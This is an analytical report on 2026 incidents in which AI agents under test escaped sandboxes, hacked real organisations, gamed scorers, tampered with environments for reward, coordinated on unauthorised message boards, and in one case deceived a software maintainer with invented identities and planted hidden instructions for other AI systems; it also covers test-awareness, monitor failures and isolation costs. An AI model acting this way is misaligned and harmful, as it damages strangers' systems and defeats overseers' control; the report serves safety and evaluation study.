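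Anthropic's Mythos 5 also went outside the limits of a UK AISI test that summer. It invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began".

In September, a misconfiguration involving DNS broke the isolation of an OpenAI training run that was meant to be offline. DNS is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* describes a research agent that used it to contact an outside chatbot. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that the access was brief and limited. The failure happened even though OpenAI had been closing connections of this kind since July.

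| Case | Intended isolation | Kind of gap | Time before discovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | No internet; software from an internal service | Flaws in a shared service that had internet access | 54 days from the first access, 11 from the agents' return in July | Break-in at Hugging Face; takeover of a research cluster at OpenAI |
| Anthropic, tests by Irregular | No internet | Connection left open by mistake | About three months for the April case, seven for the January one | Break-ins at three organisations, and at others in the January case |
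| OpenAI, test by Irregular | No internet | Connection left open by mistake | Unclear; Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | One website exploited |
| Meta, test by Irregular | No internet | Connection left open by mistake | Unclear; Meta disclosed it on 5 August | One company hacked |
| Google, tests by Irregular | Presumably no internet | Presumably the same | Unclear; Google confirmed the May hacks in September | Three companies hacked |
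| OpenAI and another lab, test by UK AISI | Internet on, with attacks restricted by instructions | No technical limit on outside targets | Up to three days | Misuse of real accounts and services |
| OpenAI, training run in September | No internet | A DNS misconfiguration | Unclear; the access was brief | Contact with an outside chatbot, with no damage reported |

### Broken boundaries and missing ones

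In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout distinguishes cases where models exploited flaws to get around isolation from cases where configuration errors had left a route open. The distinction matters because the two problems need very different remedies.

A missing boundary is easy to detect. Someone at Irregular or Anthropic could have tried to load a web page from inside the sandbox before the first run. Anthropic lists such checks, along with live monitoring of the logs, among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. The same test would not have revealed the weakness in OpenAI's ExploitGym sandbox, which had no direct internet connection. OpenAI needed several independent barriers, or a package service with no internet access, to stop its agents.

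The two kinds of failure also provide different evidence about the models. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the software's own supplier did not know about, so the July break-out is strong evidence of hacking skill. Using an open connection shows no skill in escaping, and Anthropic notes that Claude used only basic techniques once outside, such as trying weak passwords. But these cases do show how a model behaves when it comes across a real company, which no one could have observed if the sandbox had worked.

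The other two cases fit less well. In September, OpenAI had a boundary, but its staff had accidentally made a hole in it, which the agent then had to find. UK AISI chose not to put a technical boundary between its agents and the internet, and relied instead on an incomplete written instruction.

### How one contractor's error spread

A contractor that reuses a test environment for several customers also passes on any mistake in it. A spokesperson for Irregular told reporters that the Meta episode involved the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each attacked a real site whose name matched a fictional company's, and these may well have been two runs of the same exercise.

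Each developer apparently relied on Irregular for the isolation and supplied the model and the computing power. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that there was no internet access, and seems to have based this on its understanding of the arrangement rather than on a check. Irregular did not realise that the machines were online. Only the models were in a position to notice, and several did, but nobody was reading their reasoning during the runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

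None of the developers could see the others' transcripts. If Anthropic had caught the January incident at the time and told Irregular, that might have prevented Google's break-ins in May, assuming that the same fault caused them. Once somebody did check the transcripts, having a shared contractor helped spread the warning. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular also paused its tests and added safeguards for everyone.

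The four developers' cases may therefore come from a single error that all four companies failed to check for, and they are not independent evidence that developers isolate their tests badly.

### Earlier cases and later disclosures

The summer's incidents had some precedents. In March developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. In early April Sam Bowman, head of model safety at Anthropic, received an email from the company's Mythos model, then under test, telling him that it was on the internet. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), a news report, describes both episodes as forerunners of the Hugging Face attack. The comparison is a bit misleading for Mythos, because its testers had told it to try to escape, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out (thezvi,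 in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*). A requested escape still shows that the sandbox was too weak, but it isn't a sign of disobedience.

Most of the incidents disclosed in the autumn had happened earlier. In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics on 18 June. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The model's task was to invent and carry out jobs on randomly chosen web pages, so it had live internet access by design and no sandbox had failed. UA.News reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It is not clear how many of those cases began with an isolation failure and how many with an agent misusing internet access it was supposed to have.

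Two disclosures in November involved attempts that seem to have had no effect. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model tried to reach the internet after its approved connection failed. Then on 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times) includes this among the year's loss-of-control events, but it was not an isolation failure by the definition used here, because nothing left the environment. More cases from the last quarter of 2026 will probably come to light, since earlier ones took a long time to emerge.

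### Bad configuration or bad behaviour?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). The models had been told they were in a simulation and acted accordingly. The Forescout manager also emphasizes infrastructure, arguing that instructions forbidding an action are not enough if the network allows it.

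Others blamed the models. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the evaluation group Palisade Research, said of the Hugging Face attack that the models understood OpenAI did not want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". One agent's written reasoning, quoted by OpenAI, supports him. The agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further, calling the episode a significant loss of control, since the agents had taken over much of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

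OpenAI's explanation covers both the network, which it repaired, and four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had made matters worse, because agents sometimes earned a reward for tampering with their surroundings, and the tampering increased over the course of a training run.

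OpenAI says the agents' search for solutions online was a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI's findings fit this fairly well. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but many kept attacking because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so continuing the attack could not have raised their scores.

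OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Less than four weeks later, an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run unrelated to hacking.

#### Anthropic changes its mind

The best evidence in this dispute is Anthropic's later assessment, in which the company withdrew much of its first explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now faults its models' behaviour for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

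To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in about 1 per cent of its steps.

Anthropic also reran the incident from chosen points, after editing what the model had just seen. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that the internet might be real, but no less likely to go ahead. A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, and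 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier.

The other models did better in some respects. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had originally stopped on its own, which Anthropic first presented as an encouraging sign, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

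These experiments are limited because Anthropic edited the transcripts, used AI models to grade most of the results, and restarted from points where the model had already begun to misbehave. But the results count against the explanation more favorable to Anthropic's own product, which makes them more believable than results supporting that explanation would have been. METR is conducting an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

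Both faulty isolation and the models' behaviour contributed to the incidents. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and this seems plainly right. But a better-behaved model on the same open connection would have stopped at the first real company. Behaviour mattered more in OpenAI's July incident, because a model that accepted failure on an impossible task would have had no reason to attack the package service. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, on another cause, the instructions people give. He says people who give an AI system a goal and let it choose the means should not be surprised when it goes outside the scope they had in mind. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems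 were in scope.

### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's July review of 141,006 evaluation runs found six in which Claude had broken into a real system. These are the only figures from which anyone can calculate how often such break-ins happen.

141,006 ÷ 6 = 23,501

That is about one run in 23,500. There are several reasons not to treat this figure as the rate at which isolation fails.

The count of six includes only break-ins. A run in which the sandbox was online but Claude never used the connection, or used it harmlessly, would also be an isolation failure. Anthropic has not said how many such runs there were, but there were probably more than six.

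The six runs were also far from independent. Four repeated the same exercise against the same company, and all six took place in the environment of one contractor, Irregular. The rate among Irregular's tests must have been higher than the overall average of one in 23,500, perhaps much higher, while the review found none in Anthropic's other tests. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in either group, and an even worse one for another developer with different models, contractors and networks.

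The incident rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. After finding the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found no further cases of similar severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The new figure is lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely, not because the wider search made Anthropic's systems safer.

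Finally, Anthropic could count only the incidents it recognised. Its first search relied on an AI agent and missed a batch of transcripts. The second used automatic filters to select 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when tested on it, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. A search that relies on the same kind of reasoning may miss similar incidents.

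The victims were little help in finding the missing cases. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice the attack on it, but that attack was large, and Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff.

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. After 2026 no developer can reasonably claim that an agent under test would never attack a stranger's computer, or that a contractor's assurance is enough to show that a sandbox is offline. Case reports are much less useful for comparing developers. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, so a count of published cases would make it look less careful than a company that had never checked its logs. The reports also leave out tests in which isolation held, such as those where an agent looked for a way out,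 found none and went back to its task, so these cases alone cannot show which barriers work.

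## Experiments: how isolation changes what a test measures

A sealed environment protects the people outside it, but it is less like the world in which customers will use the model. This can bias a test in either direction. An agent that can't download a tool or look up a manual may fail a task it would manage with an ordinary connection, so the test understates what the model can do. An agent may also behave differently in a sealed environment, either more carefully because it suspects that testers are watching, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real.

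Isolation may provoke misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report, models tampered with their environment during training particularly often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In UK AISI's July test, agents had internet access and none tried to break out of the sandbox. Internet access gave them less reason to try, but the two cases involved different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

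### What an agent can learn from inside a sandbox

UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first they blocked all outside network access, leaving only internal relays to the language models.

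The agent worked out the institute's name, the full name of the employee running it, the cloud provider and the hardware. An internal service returned a list of more than a thousand customised models, and the agent used their names to piece together an accurate history of the institute's research themes. Many of the clues were ordinary labels in network settings and security certificates. Staff tried to close the gaps after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information another way. It also concluded that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation.

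The experiment tested only one agent, which had been told to look, so it shows how much a sandbox can reveal but not how often an agent busy with another task would go searching. Removing every identifying detail may not help much because, as AISI points out, an empty environment can also suggest a test. Testers can invent the old files and half-finished projects that a working computer usually has, but then they have to keep the details consistent.

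### Telling a test from real use

Researchers have also measured how well models recognise tests in general. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked closed questions about each, such as whether somebody wanted a practical task done or wanted to measure the model's performance. For each model they picked up to five questions, from a list of 20, that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. Each record then got a score:

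score = number of "test" answers ÷ number of questions asked

The main result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The models scored from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. In an earlier study, summarised by Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine models and reported values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent runs. The two studies used different records, so the figures don't form a trend.

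The method also affects the scores. A fixed list of questions understated some models' recognition by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. In a separate experiment, differences in which model had written the real-use records accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores.

Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This is reasonable for chatbots if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. It is less convincing for agents, because the models in this experiment read a finished record, whereas an agent in a sandbox can look around for more clues, as OpenClaw did.

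A model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite two figures from 2025. Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

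#### From recognition to behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from researchers who altered models' internal activity. According to Li and colleagues, several groups found that strengthening or removing the signals associated with test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

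A model that thinks everything is fictional may look more dangerous in a test than it would be in ordinary use. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, telling the model plainly that its target was live stopped the original form of the attack. Testers mostly worry about the opposite case, where a model behaves well, or deliberately underperforms, because it has noticed the test.

### 122 runs with the internet on

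UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which agents worked on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran seven models on an existing range and a new one to compare the two ranges, with 122 runs in total. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. Staff left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

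The 19 unsanctioned actions took place in 10 of the runs. The percentages below follow from its counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

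The 21 per cent figure is a shaky estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But the prompt doesn't explain every case, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

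A sealed version of this test would have had no maintainer to deceive unless somebody had thought to simulate one. Probably nobody would have, since UK AISI says it did not anticipate this use of the connection. This is a good argument for some live testing, because a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. But all 122 runs were connected to the internet. Without a sealed group for comparison, the test can't show how much of the behaviour depended on the internet and how much on the model, the task or the missing filters.

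AISI also cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. An agent that lied to someone it took for a character in an exercise would still have been dangerous, but its behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

OpenAI objected to drawing conclusions about normal use from the tests. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that they ran with reduced safeguards, "under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". UK AISI agrees about the conditions, which it chose so that it could measure the most the models could do. Results from such a setup are a poor guide to how often customers would see the same behaviour.

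### What production instructions change

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and harness of its products. According to OpenAI, the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT setup. In the technical report, the rate for Codex, its coding product, was similarly below one per cent of the original.

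This is a very large effect, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and has not given the rates or the number of runs. "Can drop" might also describe the most favourable case. Because the instructions and the harness changed together, the comparison can't show which of them caused the drop.

A hundredfold drop can still leave many incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attacks outside systems in 10 per cent of test runs. The production setup would reduce this to 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 attacks in every million similar tasks.

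How much an agent can reason also affects test results. OpenAI let some of the agents in ExploitGym reason far more than its products allow, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the unauthorised message board. A test that allowed less reasoning might have made the agents look safer.

OpenAI's comparison varied the instructions and tools but not the network. It is still relevant to isolation because developers run their sealed tests in much the same stripped-down form. The results probably overstate how often customers would see an attack. They are more relevant to cases where a thief has stolen the weights or a developer's own staff use a model without the production instructions. To learn about both customer use and these cases, a developer needs to run the test in both the production and stripped-down setups.

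### Scores on live and stored web pages

The most direct comparisons of connected and disconnected testing come from research on web agents, where the usual reason for storing pages is to make results repeatable. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), for example, provides a search service over a fixed collection of pages, so that changes to live websites don't affect scores.

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) contains 89 research tasks in eight categories, with answers that skilled people worked out. It compared agents using a large frozen set of web pages with agents using the live web, and found that they performed "comparably". For tasks that consist of searching and reading, a good stored copy of the web may therefore give much the same results as the live web.

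*LiveWeb-IE* (2026), by contrast, found that AI systems were less accurate on live web pages than on stored copies. The systems extracted specified facts from 100 pages on 10 websites, first from the stored copies and then from the current pages. The researchers kept only pages where the right answer had stayed the same. Accuracy, measured by a score that penalises both missed and wrong answers, fell on the live pages by about 15 to 17 per cent for standard methods and 8 to 9 per cent for a method called VGS.

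However, the stored copies dated from the early 2010s and the live pages from November 2025. Web design changed enormously in between, so the gap reflects the age of the pages more than the fact that they were stored. A copy made last month would probably give a much smaller gap. The result mainly shows that an offline web needs to be kept up to date.

Neither experiment covers tasks where the agent has to change something. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) argues that stored websites are inevitably incomplete because so many sites respond to what the visitor does. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that an agent using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, gets an error when it goes to a page nobody archived. *WebRetriever* (2026) adds that stored pages are a poor test of how an agent explores or copes with changes. These limitations are serious for hacking tests, since much of the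 skill is in trying things that the site's builders did not expect.

Using live websites doesn't guarantee a good test, though. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that a simple search agent completed 51 per cent of the tasks in WebVoyager, a live benchmark, partly by using Google instead of navigating the websites. Many of the tasks evidently didn't require the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

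### The dispute over live testing

Security firms have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation so that the malware they study can't harm anyone else. After the summer's incidents, some of them began to question whether AI should be tested the same way. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, says certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. He says testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what a model can do.

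Other specialists drew the opposite lesson. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said that developers should "definitely" consider an air gap as part of their responsibility to everyone else.

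All three have a commercial interest. Irregular sells AI testing, and its own configuration errors had connected models to the internet. Accenture and Todyl sell security services. They could still be right, but none of them offered measurements.

They also disagree less than it first appears, since Sidhu thinks that testing powerful models remains necessary and Lahav wants online access kept under control. The main question is how much of the real threat testers can reproduce offline. A server can run the same software behind an air gap as on the internet, so an offline test of whether a model can break into it is nearly as informative. It is much harder to reproduce a company's staff, its suppliers and the security team that notices an attack halfway through.

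Lahav's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that depend on people and on many connected organisations, but these are also the attacks that testers can least justify trying on strangers. The maintainer in UK AISI's test had not agreed to take part. Testing on volunteers, or on a company that agrees to be the target, would provide some of the realism without this problem, provided the agent could reach nobody else.

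Live testing is easier to justify when the task is harmless. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to submit an iPhone app through the real process. The researchers ran the agent in a virtual machine, gave it accounts created for the test, recorded its activity and did two trial runs first. The setup took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees. A mistake could still have annoyed someone, but the task didn't involve attacking anything.

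### Between sealed and open

**An offline web.** A stored copy of the web is the safest of the compromises. Bosse and colleagues' evidence suggests that it is adequate for research tasks if the copy is good. It also suits hacking tests that need manuals and software but no live victims. Its gaps may reveal the test, though, because an agent that gets an error from every page outside a fixed set has a fairly strong clue that it is not on the real internet.

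**Approved destinations only.** UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building into its cyber ranges the finer network controls it has already used in its other evaluations. A list of permitted sites would preserve much of the realism it wanted, since the agents had access mainly to download tools. But the attempt to plant malicious code took place on GitHub, where programmers share software, and GitHub would be an obvious site to include. A list would probably have blocked the file-transfer service the agent used to contact people, but not stopped the fake identities on GitHub. Testers would need to allow downloads and block posting, or supply a copy of the software they expect agents to need.

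A developer could test a model in two stages, starting in a sealed environment and connecting it to the internet only if it behaves well. This avoids putting an obviously reckless model online, but a model may behave well in the first stage because it has recognised the test. In capability tests, live results would be most informative for the models that do best when sealed, but those models are also the most dangerous to connect. The second stage should therefore add protections instead of simply removing the barrier. Production instructions, a list of permitted sites and monitoring that can stop a run would all help, although the results would then describe the model with those protections.

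Of the three, an offline web seems the best default for dangerous tests. The other two make more sense for ordinary tasks, or for a specific question that can't be answered using stored pages.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments ran the same models on the same hacking tasks in both sealed and connected environments. Bosse and colleagues came closest, but they gave their agents only research tasks. UK AISI did only connected runs, and OpenAI changed the instructions and tools. Both sides of the dispute therefore still rely on judgement about how much isolation distorts a dangerous-capability test.

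*Evasive Intelligence* (2026), which applies lessons from malware analysis to AI agents, recommends running the same tasks in several versions of an environment to see whether behaviour changes. To test the effect of isolation, testers could randomly assign runs to a sealed sandbox, a sandbox with an offline web, or one with a restricted live connection, keeping instructions, time and reasoning allowance the same. They would count tasks solved, successful and failed attempts to go out of bounds, and remarks about being in a test. They would also have to wipe everything between runs.

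Such an experiment would need more runs than UK AISI's, which had 43 runs of Mythos 5. Suppose a connected model goes out of bounds in 21 per cent of runs, as Mythos 5 did, and sealing the environment halves that rate. Testers would need nearly 190 independent runs in each of the two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The connected group is the difficult part, because testers would have to put a model without safeguards online and wait to see whether it attacks someone. They could start with ordinary programming tasks that require downloads, which would at least show how much a missing connection lowers the score. They could also give the third group a simulated internet convincing enough that agents treat it as real. But they would have to check that the agents were fooled, and OpenClaw's success in identifying its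 surroundings suggests that fooling them would be hard.

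## Company accounts and estimates: what isolation costs

In August 2026 OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Developers have mostly published dates, a percentage and a rough count of tokens, so any estimate in dollars has to assume prices. Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate the cost. Reporting a high cost makes a developer look conscientious and gives it an argument against stricter rules, while reporting a low one reassures investors.

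### The parts of the bill

| Part | Best figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | About 5% on top of the cost of a run | Estimated from assumed prices |
| Offline web | $2,000 to $20,000 a month for storage, plus staff | Estimated from assumed prices |
| Monitoring | Roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored | Self-reported estimate |
| Attack exercises | Hundreds of billions of tokens, or about $3 million for 300 billion | Tokens self-reported, dollars estimated |
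| Staff | Roughly 150 engineers at Anthropic, or about $1.4 million a week | Headcount reported, dollars estimated |
| Delay | Two weeks in August and 11 days in September at OpenAI | Self-reported |

None of these figures is an outside measurement.

**Stronger sandboxes.** A virtual machine needs more memory than a container, and some programs run more slowly in it. The effect on a test's total cost depends on the share spent on running commands. In most tests of agents, the model probably costs far more. If the sandbox accounts for 5 per cent of the total and stronger isolation doubles the sandbox's cost, the whole test costs 5 per cent more. The sandbox's share would be higher for an agent that compiles large programs all day, or for a dangerous run on a dedicated physical computer.

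Storage is probably the smaller expense in running an offline web. A billion pages at 100 kilobytes each take up 100 terabytes, which would cost $2,000 a month at an assumed monthly rate of $20 per terabyte. With images, at a megabyte per page, it would cost $20,000 a month. The larger expense is the staff who build simulated shops and mailboxes and update them when the real ones change. Infocom, a Greek technology news site, points out that stored pages and simulations may not train models as well as the open internet does, in which case the developer would also end up with a worse product.

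**Monitoring.** OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference they monitor, although this varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. At that rate, a developer that spends $10 million running agents in monitored tests would spend about $2 million more on monitoring. In a training run where inference takes half the computing, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the total.

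Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* describes a September incident in which a model got outside its isolated environment. OpenAI's staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after an outside chatbot first answered the model, and a reviewer picked it up three minutes later. The model carried on for nearly two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection, the costly part of the system, had worked, but OpenAI lacked a working automatic stop. Such a stop takes very little computing, though false alarms will sometimes interrupt an expensive run.

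OpenAI now requires an attack exercise before each frontier training run, according to Clubic, so the cost recurs. It also has to pay engineers to fix any weaknesses the agents find.

OpenAI moved staff onto security, safety and alignment work but did not say how many. Anthropic reportedly reassigned roughly 150 engineers. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year including overheads, 150 of them cost about $1.4 million a week. The work they would otherwise have done may be worth much more.

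Stricter rules also slow down researchers. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained on X, according to Infocom, that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which draw on many different tools and resources. Suppose that new rules take up one hour of each 40-hour week for 2,000 researchers. At the same assumed salary, the lost time would cost $25 million a year, which is more than the cost of several attack exercises but easier to overlook because no one bills for it.

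### The pauses of July to October

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped any frontier model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one at a time. OpenAI had already said in July that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

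The best-known delay followed in August, when OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. But OpenAI left a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to the new environments, and it moved safety and alignment work first.

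OpenAI stopped frontier training again after the escape of 20 September and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. According to Clubic, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. The company therefore lost time and at least part of what it had already spent on that model.

Anthropic also lost time over the summer. It halted its external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

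Isolation accounts for only part of these delays. OpenAI used the August pause to extend its monitoring as well as to harden its sandboxes, and it kept the largest run on hold partly to gather more evidence about how its models behaved. Its safety requirements also cover much more than sandboxes. In November OpenAI said that these requirements slow its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

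The pauses also resulted largely from failed isolation. If OpenAI had built the stronger environment before July, it would still have paid for the engineering, but it could have done much of that work while training continued. Building a better sandbox during an emergency stop is probably the most expensive way to do it.

When a run is paused, the developer can give some of its computers other work, so the loss depends on how much suitable work is waiting. Suppose the September stop affected 100,000 chips that would rent for $2 an hour each. Leaving them all idle for 11 days would cost about $53 million.

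### An attack exercise against a week's delay

OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens to attack its environment. Taking 300 billion tokens at an assumed price of $10 per million:

300,000 million tokens × $10 = $3 million

Producing the tokens may well have cost OpenAI less than a customer would pay for them, but OpenAI also gave up the chance to use the chips for other work.

The cost of delaying a product can be written as:

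cost of a week's delay = (extra yearly revenue ÷ 52) × margin × share of sales lost for good

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, half of that would remain after the cost of serving customers, and the developer never recovers the week's lost sales. The delay then costs about $48 million, 16 times as much as the exercise. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much this result depends on each.

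| Assumption changed | Attack exercise | One week's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $48 million |
| 900 billion tokens instead of 300 billion | $9 million | $48 million |
| $50 per million tokens instead of $10 | $15 million | $48 million |
| A margin of 20% instead of 50% | $3 million | $19 million |
| $200 million of extra revenue instead of $5 billion | $3 million | $1.9 million |
| 5% of the week's sales lost for good instead of all | $3 million | $2.4 million |

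Whether the delay or the exercise costs less depends on how valuable the product is and what share of the delayed sales the developer loses for good. The number and price of the tokens hardly matter. For a flagship model, the share of sales lost decides the result. If the model brings in $5 billion of extra revenue, the delay costs less than the exercise only if the developer eventually recovers about 94 per cent of the week's sales.

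How much a developer loses by releasing a model a week late depends on when the model's successor arrives. If the successor is also a week late, the developer loses little beyond some interest on the delayed revenue. If the successor's date is fixed, the developer loses a week of the model's sales. A developer that expects customers to leave for a rival will estimate a larger loss.

So a developer that skimps on attack exercises is more likely trying to avoid delaying a release than to save tokens. It can avoid part of that delay by attacking the environment while other work goes on.

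An exercise can also prevent a delay. On the same assumptions, an 11-day stop in training costs about $75 million if it delays the product by 11 days. A $3 million exercise would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of such a stop by four percentage points. That seems quite achievable, since OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in most of the services they attacked. The calculation leaves out repair costs, but it also leaves out harm to other people's computers, which would strengthen the case.

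### The price of an air gap

The main public argument about the drawbacks of an air gap comes from Steven Adler, who told Fortune that researchers would have to move to the data centres. Infocom reports that his doubts were about one company adopting an air gap alone, so he might view the idea more favourably if every developer had to have one.

Adler gave an argument but no figure. If a developer had to pay 1,000 researchers an extra $200,000 a year each to move, it would spend roughly $200 million more a year, and losing those who resigned instead could easily harm the developer more. Researchers also change their experiments constantly, and an air gap would slow down every change made from outside.

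OpenAI chose something cheaper. According to Clubic, its researchers still direct experiments remotely, at the price of leaving some connections for agents to attack.

Work on high-security data centres is more useful for deciding what to buy than for estimating what it would cost. A data centre built to RAND's top security level would also need defences against spies, bribery and tampered hardware, so its price would overstate the cost of a small site meant only to contain an agent during dangerous tests.

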